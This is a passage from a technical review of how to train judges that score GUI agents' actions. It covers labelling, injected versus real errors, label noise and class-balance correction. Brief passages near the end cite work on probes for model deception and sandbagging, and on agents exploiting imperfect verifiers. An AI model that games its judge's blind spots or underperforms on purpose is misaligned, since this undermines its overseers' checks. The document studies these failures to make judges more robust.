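Recording more than one path reduces the problem. *MobiBench* (2025) lists several valid actions for each recorded step. For *ElderBench* (2026), people completed each task in several ways, and a program merged matching screens into a graph, so any recorded route to the end counts as correct. Both are tests for agents, but the same labels could train a judge. The recordings also need checking. *GUI-CC* (2026) warns that GUI-Odyssey's logs may lack some operations, and uses GPT-5.5 to remove runs in which a recorded action could not have led to the next screen.

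The data is also limited because the agent never leaves the recorded path. Each step starts from the screen that the person reached, whatever the agent proposed in the previous step. GAIA therefore contains an agent's first mistakes but not the later mistakes they lead to, such as continuing to fill in a form on the wrong page.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* analysed about 1,500 runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Many of the agents' failures came from faulty planning or from misreading the state of the screen, and some became visible only several steps later. By contrast, errors in three existing training sets, drawn from human demonstrations or from altered data, were mostly simple slips that were visible immediately.

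### Labels from live runs

In a live run, the agent's mistakes have consequences, but there is no recorded action to compare with. Labels can instead be inferred from what happens next. For its exploration data, UI-Genie labels every step of a successful run as correct. For each step of a failed run, the agent tries to finish the task five times from that point, and the step counts as correct if any attempt succeeds. UI-Genie's own judge determines success, so its mistakes can feed back into its training.

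In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with human ones for process reward models, the judges that score steps of reasoning. They labelled a step in a maths solution as correct if at least one of several continuations from it reached the right answer. These labels agreed with the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the continuations.

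The labels can be wrong because a model given a wrong step can repair it, making the step look correct, or because a model given a correct step can make a later mistake, making the step look wrong. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes but more repairs. Labels from a general 32-billion-parameter model matched human judgments 63.1% of the time, slightly less than the 65.5% for labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model.

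Trying several continuations makes the first problem worse. If an agent recovers from a particular wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 41% with five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵) and 57% with eight. Recovery may be more common on a phone, where pressing Back undoes many wrong taps.

Xie and colleagues cleaned the labels by using a language model to find continuations that succeeded only by revising the step in question. They stopped counting these as successes, and agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. They then trained the judge in rounds, replacing a label with the judge's own score whenever the two differed greatly.

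In the test, each judge chose the best of eight solutions to each maths problem. The judge trained on the raw labels got 71.5% right, below the 72.7% from taking a single answer with no judge. Cleaning the labels raised this to 74.7%, and the further training raised it to 75.9%. That barely improved on taking the most common of the eight answers, which gave 75.8%.

The other option is to have people label the data. The judge in *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) learns from agents' live runs and offline examples, each labeled correct or incorrect. The judge's training set has 52,000 interactions, according to *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), about a fifth as many as GAIA's first round.

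Human labels are scarce because careful checking takes a long time. For *OSReward* (2026), a test set for judges of computer use, three people reviewed each run and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours and produced verdicts on whole runs, not on each action. A developer who can't spend that long labeling training data can still have people check a few hundred automatic labels, which is enough to roughly estimate a and b.

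### Which agent to sample

If the judge will watch one particular agent, that agent's own errors are the obvious ones to collect, though they can also be the hardest to recognise. In *MagicGUI-RMS*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge at the phone maker Honor on wrong actions from three sources. Some came from Honor's own agent, MagicGUI, working normally, and others from open agents that had misunderstood the step. The rest came from MagicGUI after a program had swapped the instruction or stitched together parts of different tasks.

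| Source of the wrong actions | Accuracy of the untrained model | Accuracy of the trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| MagicGUI, working normally | 29.5% | 68.0% |
| Other agents | 58.1% | 96.1% |
| MagicGUI, with altered inputs | 74.3% | 93.6% |

This judge would have looked nearly perfect if it had been tested on only the last two kinds. But the table doesn't prove that an agent's own errors are always harder. Li, Cao and colleagues kept other agents' actions as errors only if the intention was wrong. If only the position of a click was off, they corrected it and used the action as a correct example. MagicGUI's near misses stayed in as errors, and some may be mislabelled.

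Conventions may also account for part of the difficulty. When Li, Cao and colleagues gave one component of the judge what they call explicit operational knowledge, its accuracy on MagicGUI's ordinary errors rose from 66.7% to 96.1%.

Errors cost less to collect from weaker agents, but they are easier to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check solutions from other models of varying strength. The checkers caught a much smaller share of the wrong solutions when stronger models wrote them. Weak models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models made fewer. A judge trained on a weak agent's output could therefore miss subtler errors.

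Sampling several agents helps keep a judge from learning one agent's habits. *OSReward* uses a pool of agents because they differ in how they act, how much they write and how they fail. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, which trains agents to recover from mistakes, collects its data from OpenCUA-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus.

It also reports a controlled comparison of two agents trained on the same 90,000 ordinary steps. The first also trained on 10,000 examples of people noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and the second on 10,000 examples based on agents' mistakes. The first completed 16.1% of OSWorld tasks and the second 18.8%. When taking over a run that had already gone wrong, the first recognised 17.2% of errors and the second 26.6%. The comparison tested agents rather than judges, but it suggests that human mistakes are a poor substitute for agents' mistakes.

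### Before or after the judge

When a judge selects an agent's actions, most obvious errors disappear, and the errors that remain are those the judge scored as correct. A new judge trained only on these would have few examples of ordinary mistakes. GAIA avoids this by combining errors from both rounds, with the second round supplying 23% of all wrong examples.

Keeping only the wrong-labelled actions that the judge accepted also raises the share of false labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule labels 100 actions as wrong, of which 85 are wrong and 15 are valid alternatives. If the judge accepts 20% of the real errors and 80% of the valid alternatives, 17 real errors and 12 valid actions remain, so the share of false labels rises from 15% to 41%. The new judge is then trained to reject valid actions that the old one correctly accepted. This may be one reason why GAIA's second round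 raised accuracy by only 0.37 points, though Wang and colleagues did not test it. UI-Genie runs the same risk when it keeps wrong-labelled actions that its early judge accepted.

People could check these actions first, since they are only a small part of the full set. *MagicGUI-RMS* instead uses GPT-4o to review the trained judge's verdicts and pick out the mistakes for retraining. But on its own, GPT-4o recognised only 33.5% of MagicGUI's ordinary errors, half as many as the trained judge.

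### Why the sample ages

Collected errors are specific to the agent that made them. If developers improve the agent, some errors disappear and others make up a larger share of those that remain. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, tracked this change during the training of an agent based on Qwen3-4B. They collected failed runs from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and compared the descriptions. The typical causes shifted substantially in web shopping and search tasks. They also shifted in simulated household and science tasks, but some errors persisted throughout training.

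They also tested critics that write feedback for the agent instead of scoring its actions. Success on the science tasks was 82.9% when the critic kept learning alongside the agent, 79.1% when the agent trained without a critic, and 68.6% when the critic was frozen. A frozen critic was also worse than none on household tasks, but it still helped on shopping and search.

The frozen critic going out of date explains only part of this gap. That critic appears to have been the starting model, with no training as a critic, so the gap also includes the benefit of training a critic at all. The shopping results are better evidence that a frozen critic goes out of date, because there it did well early on and fell behind later. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also alternates between updating its critic and its agent.

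A judge can be useful even if it is less capable than the newest agent. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult maths problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But the judge still needs recent errors to learn from, and these become harder to collect as agents improve. UI-TARS 1.5 departed from the recorded action on 44% of AndroidControl's harder test steps. At that rate, an agent has to propose about 160,000 actions to produce 70,000 wrong ones, while an agent that erred on 5% of steps would have to propose 1.4 million.

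Collecting errors takes less work when the agent is sampled where it is most likely to fail. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* does this by having the agent propose several actions at each step of a successful run, using a judge to estimate how many are right, and restarting the run from steps where that estimate is low. Errors collected this way don't occur in their natural proportions.

Label noise also becomes more serious as agents improve. If a matching rule rejects 5% of correct actions, those mislabelled actions make up about 6% of the actions labelled wrong when the agent is wrong 44% of the time, but almost half when it is wrong 5% of the time.

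## Whether judges trained on injected errors catch real ones

Injected errors come with reliable labels, but a judge trained on them is useful only if it also recognises the real mistakes that agents make. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

### Spotting mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku

The clearest failure comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. The team trained three small language models to notice mistakes in step-by-step solutions to two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and filling in 4×4 Sudoku grids. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by the phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The team excluded the wrong steps from the training loss so that the models would learn to react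 to errors without learning to make them.

The team designed the injector after reading through mistakes that models had made in multiplication. In an addition, the injector gets a carry wrong half of the time. Otherwise it changes one or two digits or adds a random number between −100 and 100. In Sudoku, half of the injected moves are invalid, for example because they repeat a number in a row, and the other half fill a cell where more than one number is still possible.

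To check the injector against real multiplication errors, the team then collected 100 solutions containing an error and ran the injector 10,000 times on the step that had gone wrong. The injector reproduced the exact wrong step at least once for 95.3% of the errors with Qwen2.5, 99.0% with gemma-3 and 96.0% with Llama-3.2.

In the main test, the team cut off each solution right after its first error, had the trained model continue it, and checked whether the continuation began with an admission of error. The errors came either from the injector or from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

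| Model and task | Injected errors noticed | Model-made errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The injector covered 99% of gemma-3's multiplication errors, yet the model caught only a fifth of them. The Sudoku result is harder to interpret because the team measured coverage only for multiplication, and the Sudoku injector may have left out some common mistakes.

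High coverage didn't help much because a model's errors depend on their context. All 10,000 attempts targeted the step where the model had gone wrong. In training, however, the injector picked random steps in random problems, and there are 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers to multiply. A model would rarely have seen its own mistake at the step where it makes it.

Where an error occurs matters because a model makes mistakes where its own calculation is unreliable. For example, a checker might redo each addition and flag any answer that differs from its own. If it gets 98% of additions right, it will catch nearly all errors injected at random. But if it checks its own work and repeats its mistakes, it will catch none of them, even if the injector also produces every one. The results for Qwen2.5 show signs of this. It corrected 99% of injected multiplication errors but only 40%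 of model-made ones, and in a quarter of those failures it repeated the original wrong step.

A separate judge has this problem only where it would make the same mistakes as the agent, so the result applies most directly to a judge built from the agent's own base model. The three models were also very small by current standards, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they had to interrupt a solution rather than answer a question about it. The team didn't count how often the models objected to correct steps, so their false-alarm rates are unknown.

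The team also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

### Injected errors against GPT-4o's labels

Wu and colleagues got the opposite result with OS-Oracle. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B twice, each time with 50,000 correct actions. In one run they added 50,000 errors injected by their rules, and in the other, 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong.

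They tested both on OS-Critic Bench, their set of 738 actions with human labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed all the actions, 438 on phones, 152 on desktops and 148 on websites, and half of them are wrong. The table also includes the full OS-Oracle judge, which was trained on all 150,667 injected errors, and GPT-4o acting as a judge itself.

| Judge | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
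| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 58.3% | 35% | 18% |
| Trained on GPT-4o's labels (50,000) | 55.4% | 19% | 8% |
| Trained on injected errors (50,000) | 60.0% | 30% | 9% |
| Trained on all injected errors | 63.1% | 34% | 8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 62.2% | 46% | 22% |

Wu and colleagues publish accuracy and F1, and the last two columns follow from those. An accuracy of 58.27% for the untrained model means 430 right verdicts and 308 wrong ones. If F1 treats a correct action as the positive case, then

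F1 = 2A / (2A + 308) = 0.6623

where A is the number of correct actions that the judge accepted. This gives A = 302. There are 369 correct actions, so the judge flagged the other 67, a false-alarm rate of 18%. The remaining 430 − 302 = 128 right verdicts must be wrong actions that it caught, which is 35% of 369.

With 738 actions, each accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 738), or 1.8 points. Training on 50,000 injected errors led the judge to classify 13 more actions correctly than it did with no training. That gain is also 1.8 points and could easily be chance. The training did halve the false-alarm rate, but it slightly lowered the catch rate.

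The gap between the two trained judges is larger, at 34 actions or 4.6 points. Because both judges classified the same actions, the standard error of this gap depends on how many they disagreed about. One flagged 144 actions and the other 100, so they disagreed on at most 244, which makes the standard error at most √244, or about 16 actions. The gap is more than twice that, so it is probably not a fluke of the test set, although Wu and colleagues compared only one training run of each judge.

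But the comparison changes both the source of the errors and the quality of the labels. In the test, GPT-4o caught only 46% of the wrong actions and flagged 22% of the correct ones as wrong. If it was equally accurate when it labelled the training data, and half of those actions were wrong, then 32% of the actions it labelled wrong were actually correct. If only a fifth were wrong, the figure rises to 66%. Wu and colleagues also blame noisy labels for the poor result.

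GPT-4o also missed more than half of the wrong actions, so the "real" errors in that training set are only the ones it can recognise. A fair comparison of real and injected errors would need real errors labelled by humans, and this experiment's training data had none.

The full judge is better evidence that injected errors can work. Although it never trained on an agent's mistakes, it caught half the errors made by the model it was built from, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. It beat GPT-4o on both measures, even though shared blind spots should be most common when a judge checks the model it was built from. On live desktop tasks, it checked UI-TARS-1.5-7B's actions before they ran and raised the success rate from 29.2% to 31.0%.

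### Inserted and natural bugs in code

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on examples with bugs that contractors had inserted. McAleese and colleagues tested it on new inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had written and a contractor had already caught. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 62.8% of comparisons for natural bugs.

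This drop is in preferences, so it doesn't measure how many more natural bugs CriticGPT missed. The human competition was also stronger on natural bugs, which people find easier to spot. CriticGPT did learn to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which is a more direct sign of mismatch. On natural bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had trained with more computing power. McAleese and colleagues made up for this with a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and favours those that raise more problems. Contractors preferred CriticGPT with this search to ChatGPT in 62.7% of comparisons on natural bugs.

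CriticGPT also caught errors that nobody had planted or noticed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings.

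McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any inserted bugs, using only ratings of critiques of unedited answers. These critics did much worse at catching both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect the ratings were the cause, because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check for. The smaller training set may also have contributed. The paper's token counts imply about 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unedited ones, so leaving out the edited answers removed more than half of the data. GPT-4, rather than people, scored this comparison.

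*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared real and injected bugs in hardware designs, using 12 language models with no special training as reviewers. Each of the 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a bug made by a code-writing model, and a version with a single injected change. In total, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct version about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%).

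These reviewers hadn't trained on either kind of bug, so the gap reflects how hard the bugs are to spot. Mahmud suggests that an injected change alters one visible token, while a real bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. All 12 models reviewed the same 42 designs, so the 504 verdicts aren't independent and are weaker evidence than 504 separate tests would be, but the difference went in the same direction for ten of the models. A test on injected errors will therefore probably overstate how well a judge catches real ones, however the judge was trained.

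Wrong labels can also look like mismatch. Mahmud's full collection of 120 designs included six versions that were labeled buggy but worked correctly. They had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers seemed to miss. Before Mahmud removed them, most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. Afterwards, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

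### The training method affects transfer

Kong and colleagues trained models on Aegis, the set of injected errors in multi-agent runs, using both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training greatly improved a 14-billion-parameter model on injected errors but barely helped on real ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer and gets a reward based on how much of it is right. The table shows the gain in F1 for naming the agents at fault.

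| Model | Training | Gain on injected errors | Gain on real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 32.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Supervised | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 43.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved all three models less than supervised training did on injected errors, but more on real ones. This fits Kong and colleagues' suspicion that supervised training teaches models the style of the synthetic runs. Some of the gains may only reflect better formatting, because the scoring rejects answers that don't follow a strict layout. The real test set also has only 184 labelled errors. However, supervised training did better in all three models at naming the type of error in real failures, though no score reached 10 out of 100.

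OS-Oracle's accuracy on real actions also rose, from 63.1% to 68.0%, when reinforcement learning followed supervised training on the same injected errors. Reinforcement learning went through the data three more times, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. Still, a poor result from supervised training on injected errors doesn't prove that the errors are useless.

### Mismatch and label noise

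Injected errors differ from real ones, and some collected errors are mislabeled. Both problems make a judge worse, but in different ways. A judge learns from clues, which are features more common among wrong examples than among correct ones. For example, suppose the agent had already tapped the same button before 30% of its wrong actions and 5% of its correct ones. The judge can learn from that gap of 25 percentage points.

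Now suppose that a share f of the examples labelled wrong are really correct, and that these false labels fall at random. For any clue x, the gap becomes

P(x | labelled wrong) − P(x | correct) = (1 − f) × [P(x | wrong) − P(x | correct)]

With f = 0.32, the estimate for GPT-4o's labels, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 17. Every clue weakens by the same factor, but none changes direction. More data can make up for this. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many examples, so here the judge needs 1/(1 − 0.32)², or about 2.2, times as many.

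More injected errors of the same kind can't fix this mismatch. If an injector never repeats a tap, repeated taps appear in none of the wrong examples and 5% of the correct ones, a gap of −5 points. The judge then learns to treat a repeated tap as a sign of a correct action, and more such examples would only strengthen that association.

False labels that cluster on particular actions do the same kind of damage, as with GAIA's Back icon. GPT-4o's false labels may have clustered in this way. If a third of its labels were false at random, the 50,000 examples would still be as useful as about 23,000 clean ones, and training on them should not make a judge worse than no training. The judge trained on them did score below the untrained model, but only by 21 actions.

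Process reward models usually learn from reasoning steps that a model wrote, so there is little mismatch between their training errors and real ones, but the labels still matter a lot. *SCAN* (2025) traces the errors in automatic labels mainly to the labelling model's limited ability. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested judges on finding the first wrong step in a solution. A judge trained on automatic "pseudo-labels" had a very low F1, and the best result came from one trained with large-scale supervision of individual steps.

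Differences in label quality help explain the conflicting results. In OS-Oracle and CriticGPT, injected errors worked better than real output, but the real output had unreliable labels or ratings. In the Berkeley experiment, a program could identify exactly which steps were wrong, so the fall in recognition came from the errors themselves, not from noisy labels. Real errors will therefore probably work better for a developer who can label an agent's actions accurately, while injected errors may work better for one who has only a weak automatic labeller.

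GAIA's matching labels lie in between. The corrections to AndroidControl suggested that about a sixth of the actions labeled wrong by matching are valid. If these labeling errors were random, training would need 1.4 times as many examples, which automatic labeling can easily supply, but the harm comes from errors that cluster.

As agents improve, label noise gets worse, and so does the mismatch between injected and real errors, because simple injected errors look less like the agents' subtler mistakes. This strengthens the case for human labels.

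The effect of the mismatch also depends on the kind of error. *Probes* are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its output. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares probes trained on text from the monitored model with probes trained on text from elsewhere. Probes for behaviour evident in the text were robust, but those for deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance were much more likely to fail when the setting changed. By analogy, injected errors should work better for training judges to catch mistakes visible on the screen, such as typing into the wrong field, than mistakes that depend on what the agent has misunderstood.

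The choice matters more if the agent also trains against the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect verifiers, concludes that the harm depends less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether the agent can find and repeat the mistake. Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning, while exploitable ones could make it stall or collapse. Leaving a type of error out of an injected training set risks making the judge exploitable, because the agent can learn to make that error and be rewarded for it. Most of the evidence comes from maths tasks and a single family of models.

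### Injected errors first, real ones later

A developer can also train a judge on both kinds of error. The most careful test of this predates today's agents. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained models to find misused variables, wrong operators and swapped arguments in Python code. For each kind of bug, they had about 150,000 injected examples and an equal number of correct functions. They also extracted a much smaller training set of real bugs from programmers' fixes on GitHub: 626 misused variables, 872 wrong operators and 469 swapped arguments. They kept these real bugs among tens of thousands of correct functions.

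They first confirmed the mismatch. A detector trained on injected variable bugs was close to perfect on new injected ones, but its catch rate fell by 56% when these were replaced with real bugs. They then compared ways of combining injected and real bugs, testing each on real code in which bugs were rare. The table covers misused variables and wrong operators.

| Training | Misused variables: precision | Catch rate | Wrong operators: precision | Catch rate |
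|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real only | no alarms | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Both at once | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Injected, then injected but rare | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Injected, then real and rare | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

The second stage in the last row changes both the type of bug and the share of wrong examples, so comparing it with the first row doesn't isolate the effect of either. The fourth row is the control, because its second stage has the same proportions but uses injected bugs. Switching to real bugs raised the number caught from 21 to 46 of 336 misused variables, and from 29 to 216 of 491 wrong operators. Precision rose too, so the detectors weren't just flagging more code. This is stronger evidence for real errors than GAIA's comparison with UI-Genie, because only the bugs differ.

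Putting all the injected and real examples into one training set worked badly because the injected misused-variable bugs outnumbered the real ones by 235 to 1. Training on the real bugs last gives them more influence. There were too few real bugs to train on alone, at least for misused variables, where a detector trained only on real bugs never reported a bug.

The second stage can also make a detector flag too few bugs. When He and colleagues applied it to an older type of network, precision on misused variables rose from 1% to 57%, but the network caught only 4 of the 336 bugs. Even with their main model, the catch rate fell when they added a little real data. It began to recover once they used around a sixth to a third of the real training set, or roughly 100 to 280 bugs.

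These were programmers' mistakes involving one or a few tokens, and the models were far weaker than current ones. A judge that starts from a large pretrained model may need fewer injected examples. Other work also suggests that more synthetic data isn't always better. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes for spam and dishonesty when only a few real examples were available. Adding examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of synthetic Java bugs, cites an earlier result in which synthetic bugs chosen for similarity to real ones worked better than a larger unfiltered set.

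For a judge of agent actions, the data for the training stage that uses real errors could be small enough for people to label. If an agent gets 20% of its actions wrong, checking 3,000 actions would yield about 600 real errors, close to the number of variable bugs that He and colleagues used.

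## What an equal split does to the judge's scores

In the last stage of training their bug detectors, He and colleagues used data in which bugs were rare, as they are in real code. Developers of judges for agents often use wrong actions for half of the training set instead. Wang and colleagues did this for GAIA "to prevent bias" during training. An equal split can make it easier to learn what errors look like, but it also changes what the judge's scores mean.

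### Why developers balance the examples

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong. A judge that calls every action correct is 98% accurate but catches no errors. A judge trained on these actions also has few errors to learn from. If training uses batches of 32 examples, the average batch contains 0.6 wrong actions, and just over half of the batches contain none.

The 98% is misleading because of how accuracy is measured, and balancing isn't the only way around that. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) make this argument for medicine in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant. About 20% were. Trained on the unbalanced data, with a threshold of 0.5, the model caught only 31% of the malignant tumours and had a false-alarm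 rate of 4%. Either balancing the training data or just lowering the threshold to 0.19 raised the catch rate to between 69% and 75%, and the false-alarm rate to between 22% and 26%.

The shortage of errors is a better reason to balance. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied a similar shortage in data on wars. Each of the 303,814 entries covered one pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 entries were for pairs at war. In logistic regression, an example with predicted probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.01. The rare events usually have higher predicted probabilities, so each one adds more information than a typical year of peace. If both kinds of example are unlimited and cost the same to collect, equal numbers are often close to the best choice.

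Errors are usually scarcer than correct actions, though, and deleting correct examples to reach 50% then wastes data. Suppose people have checked 3,000 actions and found 600 wrong ones. When the judge compares wrong and correct actions on some feature, the variance of the comparison is roughly proportional to 1/600 + 1/n, where n is the number of correct actions. That is 0.0033 with 600 correct actions, 0.0021 with all 2,400, and 0.0017 with an unlimited number. Deleting 1,800 correct actions raises the variance by 60%, while collecting more would lower it by at most 20%. King and Zeng advise against collecting more than about two to five common cases for each rare one, unless the extra cases are free.

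A third reason for an equal split is that the error rate may be unknown when training starts, or the judge may have to watch several agents with different rates. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) considers it reasonable in that case to make half the training examples errors, because a formula can later adjust the probabilities for the actual error rate.

### How the training share gets into the score

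The formula is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that an action is wrong divided by the probability that it is correct. A score of 0.9 is odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Bayes' rule splits the odds for an action x, read together with its context, into two factors:

P(wrong | x) / P(correct | x) = [P(wrong) / P(correct)] × [P(x | wrong) / P(x | correct)]

The first factor is the odds that the action is wrong before anyone has looked at it. The second is the evidence in the action itself, which is how much more common such an action is among wrong actions than among correct ones.

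Let t be the training share and e the error rate in use. For a judge that is perfectly calibrated on its training set, the reported odds are t/(1 − t) times the evidence. The odds that apply in use are e/(1 − e) times the evidence. If the evidence is the same in both places, dividing one by the other gives

corrected odds = reported odds × [e / (1 − e)] × [(1 − t) / t]

This is prior correction. With an equal split, the last factor is 1, so the reported odds equal the evidence. A score of 0.9 is odds of 9. With an error rate of 5%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.47, a probability of 0.47/1.47 = 0.32.

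| Score from a 50/50 judge | 50% of actions wrong | 20% wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.5 means that the action contains no evidence either way, so adjusting it for the error rate always gives the error rate itself. At an error rate of 1%, even an action with a score of 0.99 is as likely to be correct as wrong.

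Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, reach the same result by following the deletion of common examples. Suppose a developer keeps every wrong action and keeps each correct one with probability β. A judge trained on what remains gives a score s where the true probability is

p = βs / (βs − s + 1)

With an error rate of 5%, an equal split requires keeping 50 of every 950 correct actions. β is therefore 0.053, and a score of 0.9 again becomes 0.32.

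King and Zeng write the correction as a constant subtracted from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For an equal split, the constant is ln[(1 − e)/e], where e is the error rate. It is 0.85 at an error rate of 30%, 2.20 at 10% and 4.60 at 1%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues ran simulations that check these numbers. They trained logistic regressions on balanced data, applied them to data with the original proportions, and measured how far the log-odds were from the right level. The typical model's log-odds were too high by at least 0.7 when 30% of cases were positive, at least 2.1 at 10%, and at least 4.5 at 1%. For the tumours, the formula gives an excess of about 1.4, and the measured excess was between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on how they balanced the data.

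Having few positive examples also biases the scores, but only slightly and in the opposite direction from balancing. King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events when there are few examples. With 1,000 examples, 2% of them positive, the log-odds would be 0.02 too low by their rough formula for the simplest case. Balancing the same data would make them 3.9 too high.

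### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that wrong actions look the same in training as in use, and that correct actions do too. Elkan states the same condition for adding or removing examples, which can change the number in a class but must not change the mix within it. Deleting correct actions at random or duplicating wrong ones meets this condition, but making up new wrong examples may not.

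*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested prior correction on models built from many decision trees and trained with SMOTE, a popular technique that creates new rare cases by interpolating between existing ones. It measured calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies. Prior correction left the average error about the same (0.090 before, 0.096 after), and on one dataset it more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082. Refitting the scores to real cases held back from training reduced the average to 0.026.

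Liu's explanation is that interpolation changes what the rare class looks like. Injected errors can do the same, so the formula may give wrong probabilities for a judge trained on them, even if the error rate is known exactly.

There may be another cause, however. The same type of model had a calibration error of 0.082 with no balancing at all, so SMOTE had barely changed its calibration, and a correction for the full change in share was likely to overshoot. Duplicating rare cases, which doesn't alter the mix, also raised the error by only 0.012 on average across the models Liu tested. Very flexible models can fit individual training examples so closely that their scores on new cases may not reflect the training share as the formula predicts. A large language model trained for several passes over a small set might do the same. The formula describes a judge that is calibrated on data like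 its training data, so a developer has to check that calibration.

### What stays the same and what changes

Prior correction multiplies all the odds by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC. At a fixed threshold on the original scores, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate also stay the same.

The best threshold does change. It depends on how the cost of a miss compares with the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule is to flag an action when its true probability of being wrong is at least

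threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on corrected probabilities is 0.1. On the raw scores of a judge trained on a 50/50 split, the same decision requires a threshold of 0.31 at an error rate of 20%, 0.68 at 5% and 0.92 at 1%. A developer who leaves the raw-score threshold at 0.5 in effect treats a miss as 4, 19 or 99 times as bad as a false alarm at those respective error rates.

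A system that seems to use only the judge's ranking can also depend on a threshold. GAIA runs the top-ranked of an agent's eight proposals only if the judge classifies it as correct. Otherwise, it runs the first proposal. If the agent errs on 5% of its actions, an error score of 0.6 corresponds to a 7% chance that the action is wrong. When all eight proposals have error scores of 0.6 or more, GAIA ignores the ranking, even though most of the proposals may be correct.

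### Whether balancing improves the ranking

The correction can't change the ranking, but training on different data can. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe two opposing effects of deleting examples of the more common class. First, balancing spreads out low probabilities. With 5% of cases positive, two cases with true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 get scores of 0.16 and 0.28 after an equal split. The gap is about 12 times as large, so estimation errors are less likely to put the two cases in the wrong order. Second, the smaller training set makes those errors larger. Deletion improves the ranking where the gaps grow by more than the errors do.

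In one of the simulations, 5% of cases were positive and the condition held for 89% of the test cases. For that 89%, deletion raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75. The gain is large, but the data was artificial and the model very simple.

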